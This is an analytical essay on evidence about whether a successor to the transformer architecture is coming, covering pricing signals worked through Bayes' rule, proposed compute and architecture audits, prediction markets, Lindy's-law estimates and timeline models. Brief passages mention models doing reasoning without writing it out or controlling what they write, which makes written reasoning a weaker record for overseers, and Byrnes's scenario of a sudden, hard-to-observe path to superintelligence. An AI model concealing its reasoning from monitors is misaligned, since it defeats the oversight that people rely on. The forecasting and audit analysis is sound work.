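It gave them little idea of what the advance was. *Possible OpenAI's Q* breakthrough and DeepMind's AlphaGo-type*, a forum post from the time, records a popular guess based on the name, that Q* combined Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, with the search algorithm A*. The post says this guess had already been refuted. o1 was probably still a transformer, so an observer who correctly judged Q* to be important would probably have been wrong to take it for a new architecture.

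One success also doesn't show how reliable such leaks are. People remember Q* because o1 followed, but rumours that came to nothing are easy to forget, and nobody can calculate a success rate without counting them.

### Reasoning that stays inside the model

A design that reasoned in internal numbers would need fewer written steps for a problem of the same difficulty. Customers could notice this if the number of reasoning tokens on their bills fell while the model's scores did not. Being unable to read the reasoning would not be evidence of such a design, because OpenAI has shown users only summaries of o1's reasoning since the launch, although the model writes it out.

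Shorter written reasoning doesn't require a new architecture. According to IT之家, Kaplan accepts that stronger pretrained models can do more of their reasoning without writing it out. He also notes that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning when told to. Better training could produce either change, and both make the written steps a less reliable record of the model's reasoning.

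GPT-6 Astra comes closest to showing this sign because it reportedly loops some of its layers, but it is still a transformer.

### A worked example with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows how much such evidence should change an estimate. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 5% chance that a laboratory's next model uses a successor to the transformer. The model is then released with the same price per token at a million tokens as at a thousand. The probabilities here are invented.

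If the model is a successor, the chance of flat pricing is 80%. If it isn't, there is a 40% chance that the laboratory uses a hybrid or sparse attention, which would also lead to flat pricing 80% of the time. In the remaining 60% of cases it uses full attention, and cheaper hardware or a commercial decision leads to flat pricing 30% of the time. The chance of flat pricing without a successor is therefore

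0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.50,

and Bayes' rule gives

P(successor, given flat pricing) = (0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.5) = 0.078.

Flat pricing is only 1.6 times as likely with a successor as without one, so it raises the estimate from 5% to about 8%.

If the model is also faster on long texts and accepts longer ones, these two signs add very little to the first, because a hybrid would tend to produce all three together. Treating them as independent would multiply the odds by 1.6 three times and wrongly raise the estimate to 18%.

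General price cuts are an even weaker sign, because they are common. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the price of a given level of performance had fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. A laboratory that halves its price over three months is only keeping up with the trend.

Now suppose the outsider finds code for running the model that reserves memory for a fixed-size state and none for keys and values. Most successors would leave no such public trace, so the chance of finding it might be 30% if the model is a successor. If it isn't, the code could appear only through a mistake or an abandoned experiment, with a chance of perhaps 0.3%. The same calculation raises the estimate from 5% to 84%. A sign that rarely appears can be much stronger evidence than one that nearly always does, if almost nothing else produces it.

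### Disclosures that would make the question checkable

In September 2026 Anthropic proposed that laboratories regularly publish measurements of how much of their research is done by AI, how well they oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their compute. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives Anthropic's first figures. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. In a sample week in July, safety work received about 6% of the compute used for AI research and development.

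These numbers would help outsiders follow the pace of research, but a laboratory could report the same figures whether its next model was a transformer or a successor.

Compute is relatively easy to check. Anthropic calls it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as quoted in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that outside auditors confirm that a company uses its known chips as it reports and has no hidden ones. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every job with its chip-hours, user, model and data. Dean and Larsen think auditors could keep the error to about 6%, even if a company tried to deceive them.

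An audit of that kind could reveal a large training run but would miss the discovery of a new architecture. The largest runs that Chen and colleagues used to fit their scaling curves took 10²⁰ operations. A company with the equivalent of a million Nvidia H100 chips could do that much arithmetic in under a second. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose treating work that uses little compute as negligible. That makes sense for slowing AI down, but it excludes the small experiments in which a steeper scaling curve would first appear.

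Loss at matched compute would be much more informative. An auditor could supervise matched runs of a laboratory's old and new designs and publish only the compute-equivalent gain at each budget. Comparing designs from one laboratory avoids the differences in tokenizers and data that thezvi thinks make it hard to compare companies. If the gain grew with the budget, the cause might still be a change within the transformer.

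Auditors need some access to the architecture to identify the cause. Six METR employees have had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems at Anthropic since October 2026, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They have no access to model architecture, customer data or legally privileged information, so even they can't report whether Anthropic has replaced attention.

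Anthropic could let auditors check whether a model has stopped storing past tokens without showing them the whole design. The auditors could measure how much memory the running model uses as its text grows from 10,000 to a million tokens. Memory use keeps growing if even a few layers use attention, but stays level if the model has a fixed-size state. The test couldn't tell a hybrid from a model with a compressed cache, because memory use grows slowly in both, but it would distinguish either from a model that had stopped storing past tokens.

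Any legal duty to disclose would also need a suitable test for which models it covers. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that most of the Claude models released in 2026 did not reach. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, Anthropic founder Sam McCandlish says the company has since June recommended lowering the threshold to 10²⁵, and wants regulators to consider what models can do as well as the size of a training run. A successor that needed a hundredth of today's compute could fall below either threshold.

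## Forecasts, wagers and surveys

Outsiders can seldom check which design a leading model uses, but many have bet on the answer or predicted when the transformer will be replaced. Their forecasts show how much well-informed people disagree, though they contain no new measurements. Some of the disagreement comes from how the questions are worded.

### The Frankle and Rush wager

Machine-learning researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush have a bet on whether a "Transformer-like model" will still be the state of the art in most benchmarked language tasks on 1 January 2027. Frankle bet that it will. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?* is a play-money market on the outcome, and its price serves as the crowd's estimate of the probability. On Metaculus, which combines forecasters' estimates without any trading, will_aldred and elifland posted nearly the same question about the same date,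 *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024).

| Site | Date | Chance of a transformer-like leader | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | October 2024 | 72% | 13 |
| Metaculus | earlier in 2025 | 90% | 16 |
| Metaculus | 22 November 2025 | 98% | 19 |
| Manifold | 17 August 2025 | 56% | 126 |
| Manifold | 19 April 2026 | 64% | 129 |

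A Manifold trader who trusted the Metaculus figure could have bought at 64% and expected a profit of about 53%. Either too few traders cared about play money that would be tied up until January, or traders were unsure how Frankle and Rush would settle the bet.

The proposition doesn't define "Transformer-like", which is good reason for doubt. A commenter on Manifold asked about Jamba, which mixes attention layers with Mamba layers, and got no ruling. Another commenter relays the only ruling on the page, in which Rush says that a mixture of experts counts as a transformer as long as the experts are transformers. That doesn't settle whether a leading hybrid such as Kimi K3.1 Pro counts, since it has attention in only about a quarter of its layers. A lenient judge could accept even Mamba, because its update can be rewritten as a form of attention without the softmax. The judges would have to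 guess about the leading closed models, whose designs are mostly secret.

If hybrids count, Frankle will almost certainly win, because no known model without attention performs nearly as well as the best models. But his win would show only that nothing had displaced attention by 2027. Traders' reasons for their bets also have little to do with whether transformers are good enough. One sold a bet against the transformer after concluding that researchers would mostly stop looking for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning. Another, on Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?*, expected laboratories to avoid the expense of a large training run on a new design.

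### A question that would resolve cleanly

Some bets are hard or impossible to settle. Dubach reports in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* that Sam Altman told a room of students he would bet that there is an undiscovered architecture that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM. Altman gave no date in the remark as Dubach quotes it, so no result could count against him. Another Manifold market is on whether transformers are the last technology needed for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can). Its resolution depends partly on statements by leading researchers, who already disagree about this and may still disagree after AGI arrives.

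Small differences in wording can also produce very different prices. In February 2026, Manifold's *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?* stood at 16%. A few months earlier, another Manifold market, *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027*, gave a 63% chance that this model will resemble a transformer, which leaves 37% for some other design. The first question covers most uses of deep learning, including vision and time-series forecasting, while the second concerns a single model chosen by the question's author. The markets had five and ten traders, so neither price means much.

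Manifold's *Will a new deep learning paradigm replace the transformer by the end of 2024?* has the strictest wording, and it resolved to no. The new method had to contain no attention layers, show better scaling laws than transformers and power several leading models. Those tests are sensible, but practitioners also had to "commonly" recognize the method as superior, which is a matter of opinion. The ban on attention layers would also have excluded a model with 99 recurrent layers and one attention layer.

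A clearer question would offer three answers and name the public record used to choose among them. It could ask, for example, what kind of model will lead the open-weight ranking of the testing company Artificial Analysis on 31 December 2028. The answer would be "transformer" if at least half of the layers listed in the model's configuration file use attention, "hybrid" if some but fewer than half do, and "successor" if none do. MiniMax M2 would count as a transformer, Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hybrid and a pure Mamba-2 model as a successor. The question should also state that sliding-window attention counts as attention, and name a second ranking in case the first is discontinued. It leaves out closed models because nobody could verify the answer for them.

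That question covers only replacement, so a breakthrough needs a separate question. Forecasters could be asked whether anyone will publish, by the same date, matched training runs in which a new design's compute-equivalent gain over a well-tuned transformer at least triples as compute rises a thousandfold. The transformer would have passed this test against the LSTM, since its gain grows about sevenfold over that range on the curves fitted by Gundlach and colleagues. The improved transformer that Chen and colleagues tested would fail, because its gain would grow only 1.3-fold.

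### Lindy's law and the next invention

Scott Alexander estimated how soon another invention as important as the transformer might arrive in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The post responds to people who argue that AGI is too far away to worry about because language models can never become AGI. Alexander accepts their premise about language models for the sake of argument, but disputes the conclusion that AGI is far away.

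His tool is Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted T years will last about T more. To get a probability from it, assume that the present is a random moment in the idea's reign. If the whole reign lasts L years, the share already past, T/L, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The reign ends within the next t years if L is less than T + t, or in other words if T/L is greater than T/(T + t). The chance of that is

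P = 1 − T/(T + t) = t/(T + t).

(Strictly, the derivation also treats every order of magnitude of L as equally likely beforehand.)

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the formula gives it a 3/12 = 25% chance of being replaced within three years and a 50% chance within nine. For deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% after a little over five years. He notes that people who expect language models alone to reach AGI think it will take about three to five years. The 25% is less alarming than it sounds because the formula has a long tail, and the transformer's chance of replacement reaches 90% only after 81 years.

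### How solid the 25% is

The answer depends heavily on which idea has to go. Alexander's list of landmarks runs from the neural networks of the 1950s to the reasoning models of 2024, and the formula gives a different result for each:

| Idea to be replaced | Age in 2026 | Chance within 3 years | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models (2024) | 2 | 60% | 83% |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 25% | 53% |
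| Deep learning (2010) | 16 | 16% | 38% |
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 | 5% | 14% |

Alexander argues against the bottom row. He reasons that the human brain is a neural network, so AGI will very likely be one too, and that deep learning seems a reasonable way to imitate how the brain learns. That leaves the transformer and deep learning, and sceptics disagree about which is at fault. The transformer's age is relevant to those who blame the structure of the network, such as Llion Jones, while the lower figures for deep learning are relevant to Ilya Sutskever's complaint about how models learn.

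It is also unclear when an architecture's dominance begins. In June 2017 the LSTM was 20 years old but had led machine translation for only about three. The formula gives a 13% chance of replacement within three years if we use the LSTM's age, and 50% if we use its time in the lead. The transformer did replace it within about three years.

The formula uses only the idea's age, and a single age isn't enough to test whether it works. In mid-2018, when the transformer was a year old, it had a one in nine chance of lasting until 2026 by Lindy's law, and it did last. One unlikely survival doesn't refute the rule, especially since people ask about the transformer's age only because it survived. A better test, which Alexander doesn't offer, would be to list the leading architectures of the past with the years each one led, and count how often the formula was right.

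He considers whether the next idea will be harder to find because researchers have already found the easy ones, but he thinks growing numbers of researchers usually offset this. Because AI research has grown so fast and AI systems are about to join in, he expects the next paradigm to come sooner than Lindy's law predicts. Suppose research effort doubles every three years. The next three years would then contain more effort than the past nine, and applying the formula to effort instead of time would raise the chance of replacement in those three years from 25% to 53%.

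But only effort spent on alternatives should count, and most of the new researchers work on improving transformers. If the number looking for a replacement stayed constant, the chance would still be 25%. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten doubted that AI would help much either, arguing that language models are bad at finding ideas outside the established framework. Another reader replied that people are bad at this too.

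A new idea must also be scaled up before it matters. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but Alexander says most of that time went into building larger systems, which now exist. Moonshot's experience supports him, since the company scaled its hybrid almost sixtyfold in less than a year. That hybrid suited existing chips and kept much of the attention mechanism, so a less conventional design would probably take longer. If scaling took one year, the chance of a working system within three years would fall to 2/11, or 18%. If it took two years, the chance would be 10%.

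The weakest point in Alexander's argument, which he doesn't address, is that the next invention as important as the transformer may not be the one AGI lacks. If there were an even chance that it is, his 25% would fall to 12.5%, even before allowing time to scale the invention up. So his figure is best read as a reason not to assume that AGI must be decades away if it needs a breakthrough, rather than as an estimate to plan around.

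### Whether new paradigms wait for old ones to fail

Alexander's second argument doesn't depend on Lindy's law. He says new paradigms have let progress continue once the old one stopped turning scale into results efficiently. Language models still improve with scale, so laboratories have no reason to gamble on anything else. If scaling stopped producing improvements, he expects a few months of confusion while laboratories tried the proposals they already had, and then progress would resume where it had stopped. He concludes that extrapolating current progress is the best forecast even if language models eventually need a successor.

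Reasoning models fit this account fairly well, because they arrived while OpenAI's pretraining loss was barely falling. The transformer fits less well, since recurrent translation systems were still improving when it overtook them. Evidently, a new paradigm can arrive before the old one stalls.

The argument also assumes that one of the existing proposals will work. So far, no published architecture without attention has shown a clearly steeper scaling curve than a modern transformer, so the few months of confusion could turn into years.

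Language models may also fall short without visibly plateauing. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes once predicted that they would plateau, and in June 2026 he added a note to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* regretting the word. He points out that chess engines show no sign of a plateau, and each version of Stockfish easily beats the one before, but they aren't going to take over the world. Language models might likewise keep getting better at some things and stay bad at others that matter more. Benchmark scores would then keep rising, and laboratories would see little reason to look for what the models lack.

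### A new paradigm without warning

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) expects the next paradigm to arrive suddenly and to come from something other than language models. He predicts that language models will never be able to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year without human help, whatever training or tools developers add. Groups of people can do this, so he argues that some learning algorithm must be able to. He thinks this algorithm has a "simple(ish) core", because its design fits into the human genome and the same unmodified brain invented farming, science and rockets. He expects the next paradigm "probably 5 to 25 years" from 2025.

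That is later than Lindy's law would suggest, but Byrnes's other estimates are far more extreme. He guesses that a human-level system could be trained from scratch on something like one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the compute that went into language models in 2022. Using his figure for GPT-4, that is about 2 × 10²² operations, or 1/5,000 of the threshold in California's SB 53. He thinks that once the approach did anything impressive, reaching superintelligence would take perhaps 0 to 30 more person-years of research and zero to two calendar years.

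Byrnes expects so little warning because a system that worked things out for itself would look useless until it could do something language models can't, and by then most of the work would be over. Language models, by contrast, are useful early because they imitate human text. He compares such a system to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned board games by playing itself. He says that getting such a program to the level of a skilled human is hard, but getting it from there to far beyond any human takes little extra work. Large chip orders, product launches and benchmark records would all come too late to serve as warnings, if they came at all.

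A long reply to *Foom & Doom 1* accepts that a new paradigm could emerge but disputes that it would arrive suddenly. Its author argues that weaker versions would come first and that developers would combine them with language models, so the gains would show up in existing trends. The new method would also work on a huge cluster well before it could run on a gaming card. Transformer-based models, too, have a simple core that a 30-page guide could explain, but they took years of research to get this far. The author estimates that even AlphaZero's progress from skilled to strongly superhuman play would take about 30 to 300 times more compute, so people could observe it happening.

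The transformer's history supports the reply, since it had precursors and was ahead of its rivals by only a modest amount in 2017. Byrnes's main evidence is the brain, which shows that a better learner is possible but not that people will find it all at once. He also used the Riemann hypothesis, then a famous open problem, as an example of something that money and fame can't speed up. AI helped to prove it in November 2026, which counts against his expectation that language models would remain ordinary research tools like search engines.

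Other commenters on that page think his date is too optimistic. One writes that if language models fail, there is no compelling reason to expect anything much better within ten years, since neuroscientists have long studied the brain without finding its core algorithm. Another answers that 3 × 10²³ operations, very roughly the computation a human brain does in a lifetime, cost about $200,000 in 2025 and should cost about $30,000 five years later. Many more people could then afford to experiment at that scale. The second commenter thinks this alone supports at most a 25% chance of AGI by a new route within ten years. By comparison, Lindy's law gives a 53% chance that the transformer will be replaced in that time.

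### How timeline models treat a missing invention

The people who expect AGI soonest mostly don't model the need for a new invention separately. *AI Futures Model* (2025) is from the AI Futures Project, known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development. The model extends the trend in METR's time horizons until they are long enough for AI to replace a company's programmers. It then estimates how quickly AI would acquire "research taste", the ability to choose and interpret experiments. It allows for slower growth in compute and for help from AI, but has no separate term for a breakthrough. The trend already includes the effects of earlier inventions, such as reasoning models, so extending it assumes either that new ones will keep coming at a similar rate or that AI won't need them.

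The forecasters handle the rest by judgment. Eli Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown flaws in the model and a possible shortage of data. He also moved his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. Daniel Kokotajlo thought it plausible that current systems are limited in continual learning and by the amount of data they need. He suspected that larger versions of the same systems could automate AI research without solving either problem, for instance by learning from thousands of deployed agents at once, and that the automated researchers would then find the new paradigm. He also mentioned giving new paradigms a yearly chance of changing the slope of the trend, which the model doesn't do.

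An invented example shows the effect of such a term. Suppose that, if present methods are enough, AI has a 70% chance of reaching some milestone within 5 years and a 95% chance within 20. Now suppose there is a 40% chance that they aren't enough, and that the milestone then arrives a year after an invention whose timing follows Lindy's law. The chance of reaching the milestone within 5 years falls from 70% to 54%, and the chance of still waiting after 20 years roughly triples, from 5% to 16%. People who judge a model by its median can easily underrate a possible missing invention, because the median doesn't show how much the chance of a very long wait has grown.

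AI Futures Project also uses Lindy's law, but to defend extrapolation, on the grounds that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. METR's trend began in 2019, so by the same formula it had roughly a 30% chance of breaking in either direction within three years of the forecast.

After METR's report on Anthropic, the group's forecasters judged that an AI able to do all of AI research would probably arrive in 2027, and Lifland moved his median from about 2030 to that year. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi reports that they also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. thezvi's own estimate that AI will be able to do all of AI research in 2027 is somewhat under 50%. These dates leave people almost no time to invent a successor to the transformer and scale it up, so the forecasts are in effect bets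 that present methods suffice or that AI will find whatever is missing.

Naam objects that such forecasts rest on benchmarks and imply that AI will soon do jobs lasting years, while OpenAI's agents still reliably complete only short jobs. His objection is a fair reason to doubt the dates, but it does less to weaken the claim about research, because an AI that completes long research jobs only some of the time could still find a better architecture if testing each idea takes few resources.

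### Pachocki's avalanche

Jakub Pachocki's warning that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could come "as soon as 2027" depends on the same possibility. According to Free Press Journal, he reasons that simple ideas in deep learning have often gone unnoticed for years. He compares what might happen to the run of mathematical results that followed an upgrade to OpenAI's models, and thezvi quotes him as saying that "such a sudden transformation is plausible in deep learning research too".

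Pachocki says "plausible" and "as soon as", so he is warning about the earliest possible date without giving a probability. He will not have been wrong if 2027 passes without an avalanche. But the earliest date matters more than the most likely one for the limits he proposes on AI development.

The transformer mostly combined existing parts, which supports the premise. The comparison with mathematics is weaker, because a computer can check a proof, while an idea for pretraining needs experiments and may behave differently at larger scale. Still, experiments as small as those of Chen and colleagues can reveal a change in a scaling curve, and a laboratory could have its agents run thousands of them. But such an avalanche might consist of better data, better optimizers and small changes to the network, and leave attention in place.

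### Surveys of researchers

The most quoted survey on the subject comes from a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which published the results in March (AAAI, 2025). Landymore reports in *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions Into a Dead End* that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up" current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to AGI.

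*Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 67% of the 475 respondents worked in universities and 19% in companies. The 76% would be accurate to within about four points if they had been a random sample, but they chose to answer, and more than half were in North America. The figure therefore describes mainly academic researchers with an interest in the question. Staff at the leading laboratories, who see unreleased models but also have money at stake, could have answered very differently.

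The wording is a bigger problem, because "current AI approaches" covers far more than transformers and "scaling up" could exclude better training. Someone who thought transformers would reach AGI with a new form of reinforcement learning could still have answered "very unlikely". The question also set no date. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists the shortcomings the panel saw in current systems, including long-term planning, continual learning and a structured memory of past events. New training might fix some of these without a new architecture.

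The answers are also old, since the panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, before most of the growth in METR's time horizons. Some respondents would surely answer differently now, though those who doubted scaling because of continual learning would have less reason to change their answer.

A choice between "likely" and "unlikely" can hide how unsure people are. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, written the month the survey came out, Carlini (2025) says he would not be surprised if language models outperformed human experts at most economically useful mental work within three to five years. He would also not be surprised if they had improved only in ordinary ways.

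The wording of a survey question also affects the dates people give. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of every occupation, although the two milestones are close in meaning.

A survey about the transformer would have to separate compute, training and architecture. It could describe one concrete job, such as running a company's launch in a new country for a year, and ask how likely an AI is to do it by 2030 and by 2040. Respondents would then answer again, assuming that attention remains the main way the model moves information but that any training method is allowed. Much lower estimates the second time would indicate that a respondent thinks AI needs a successor to the transformer.
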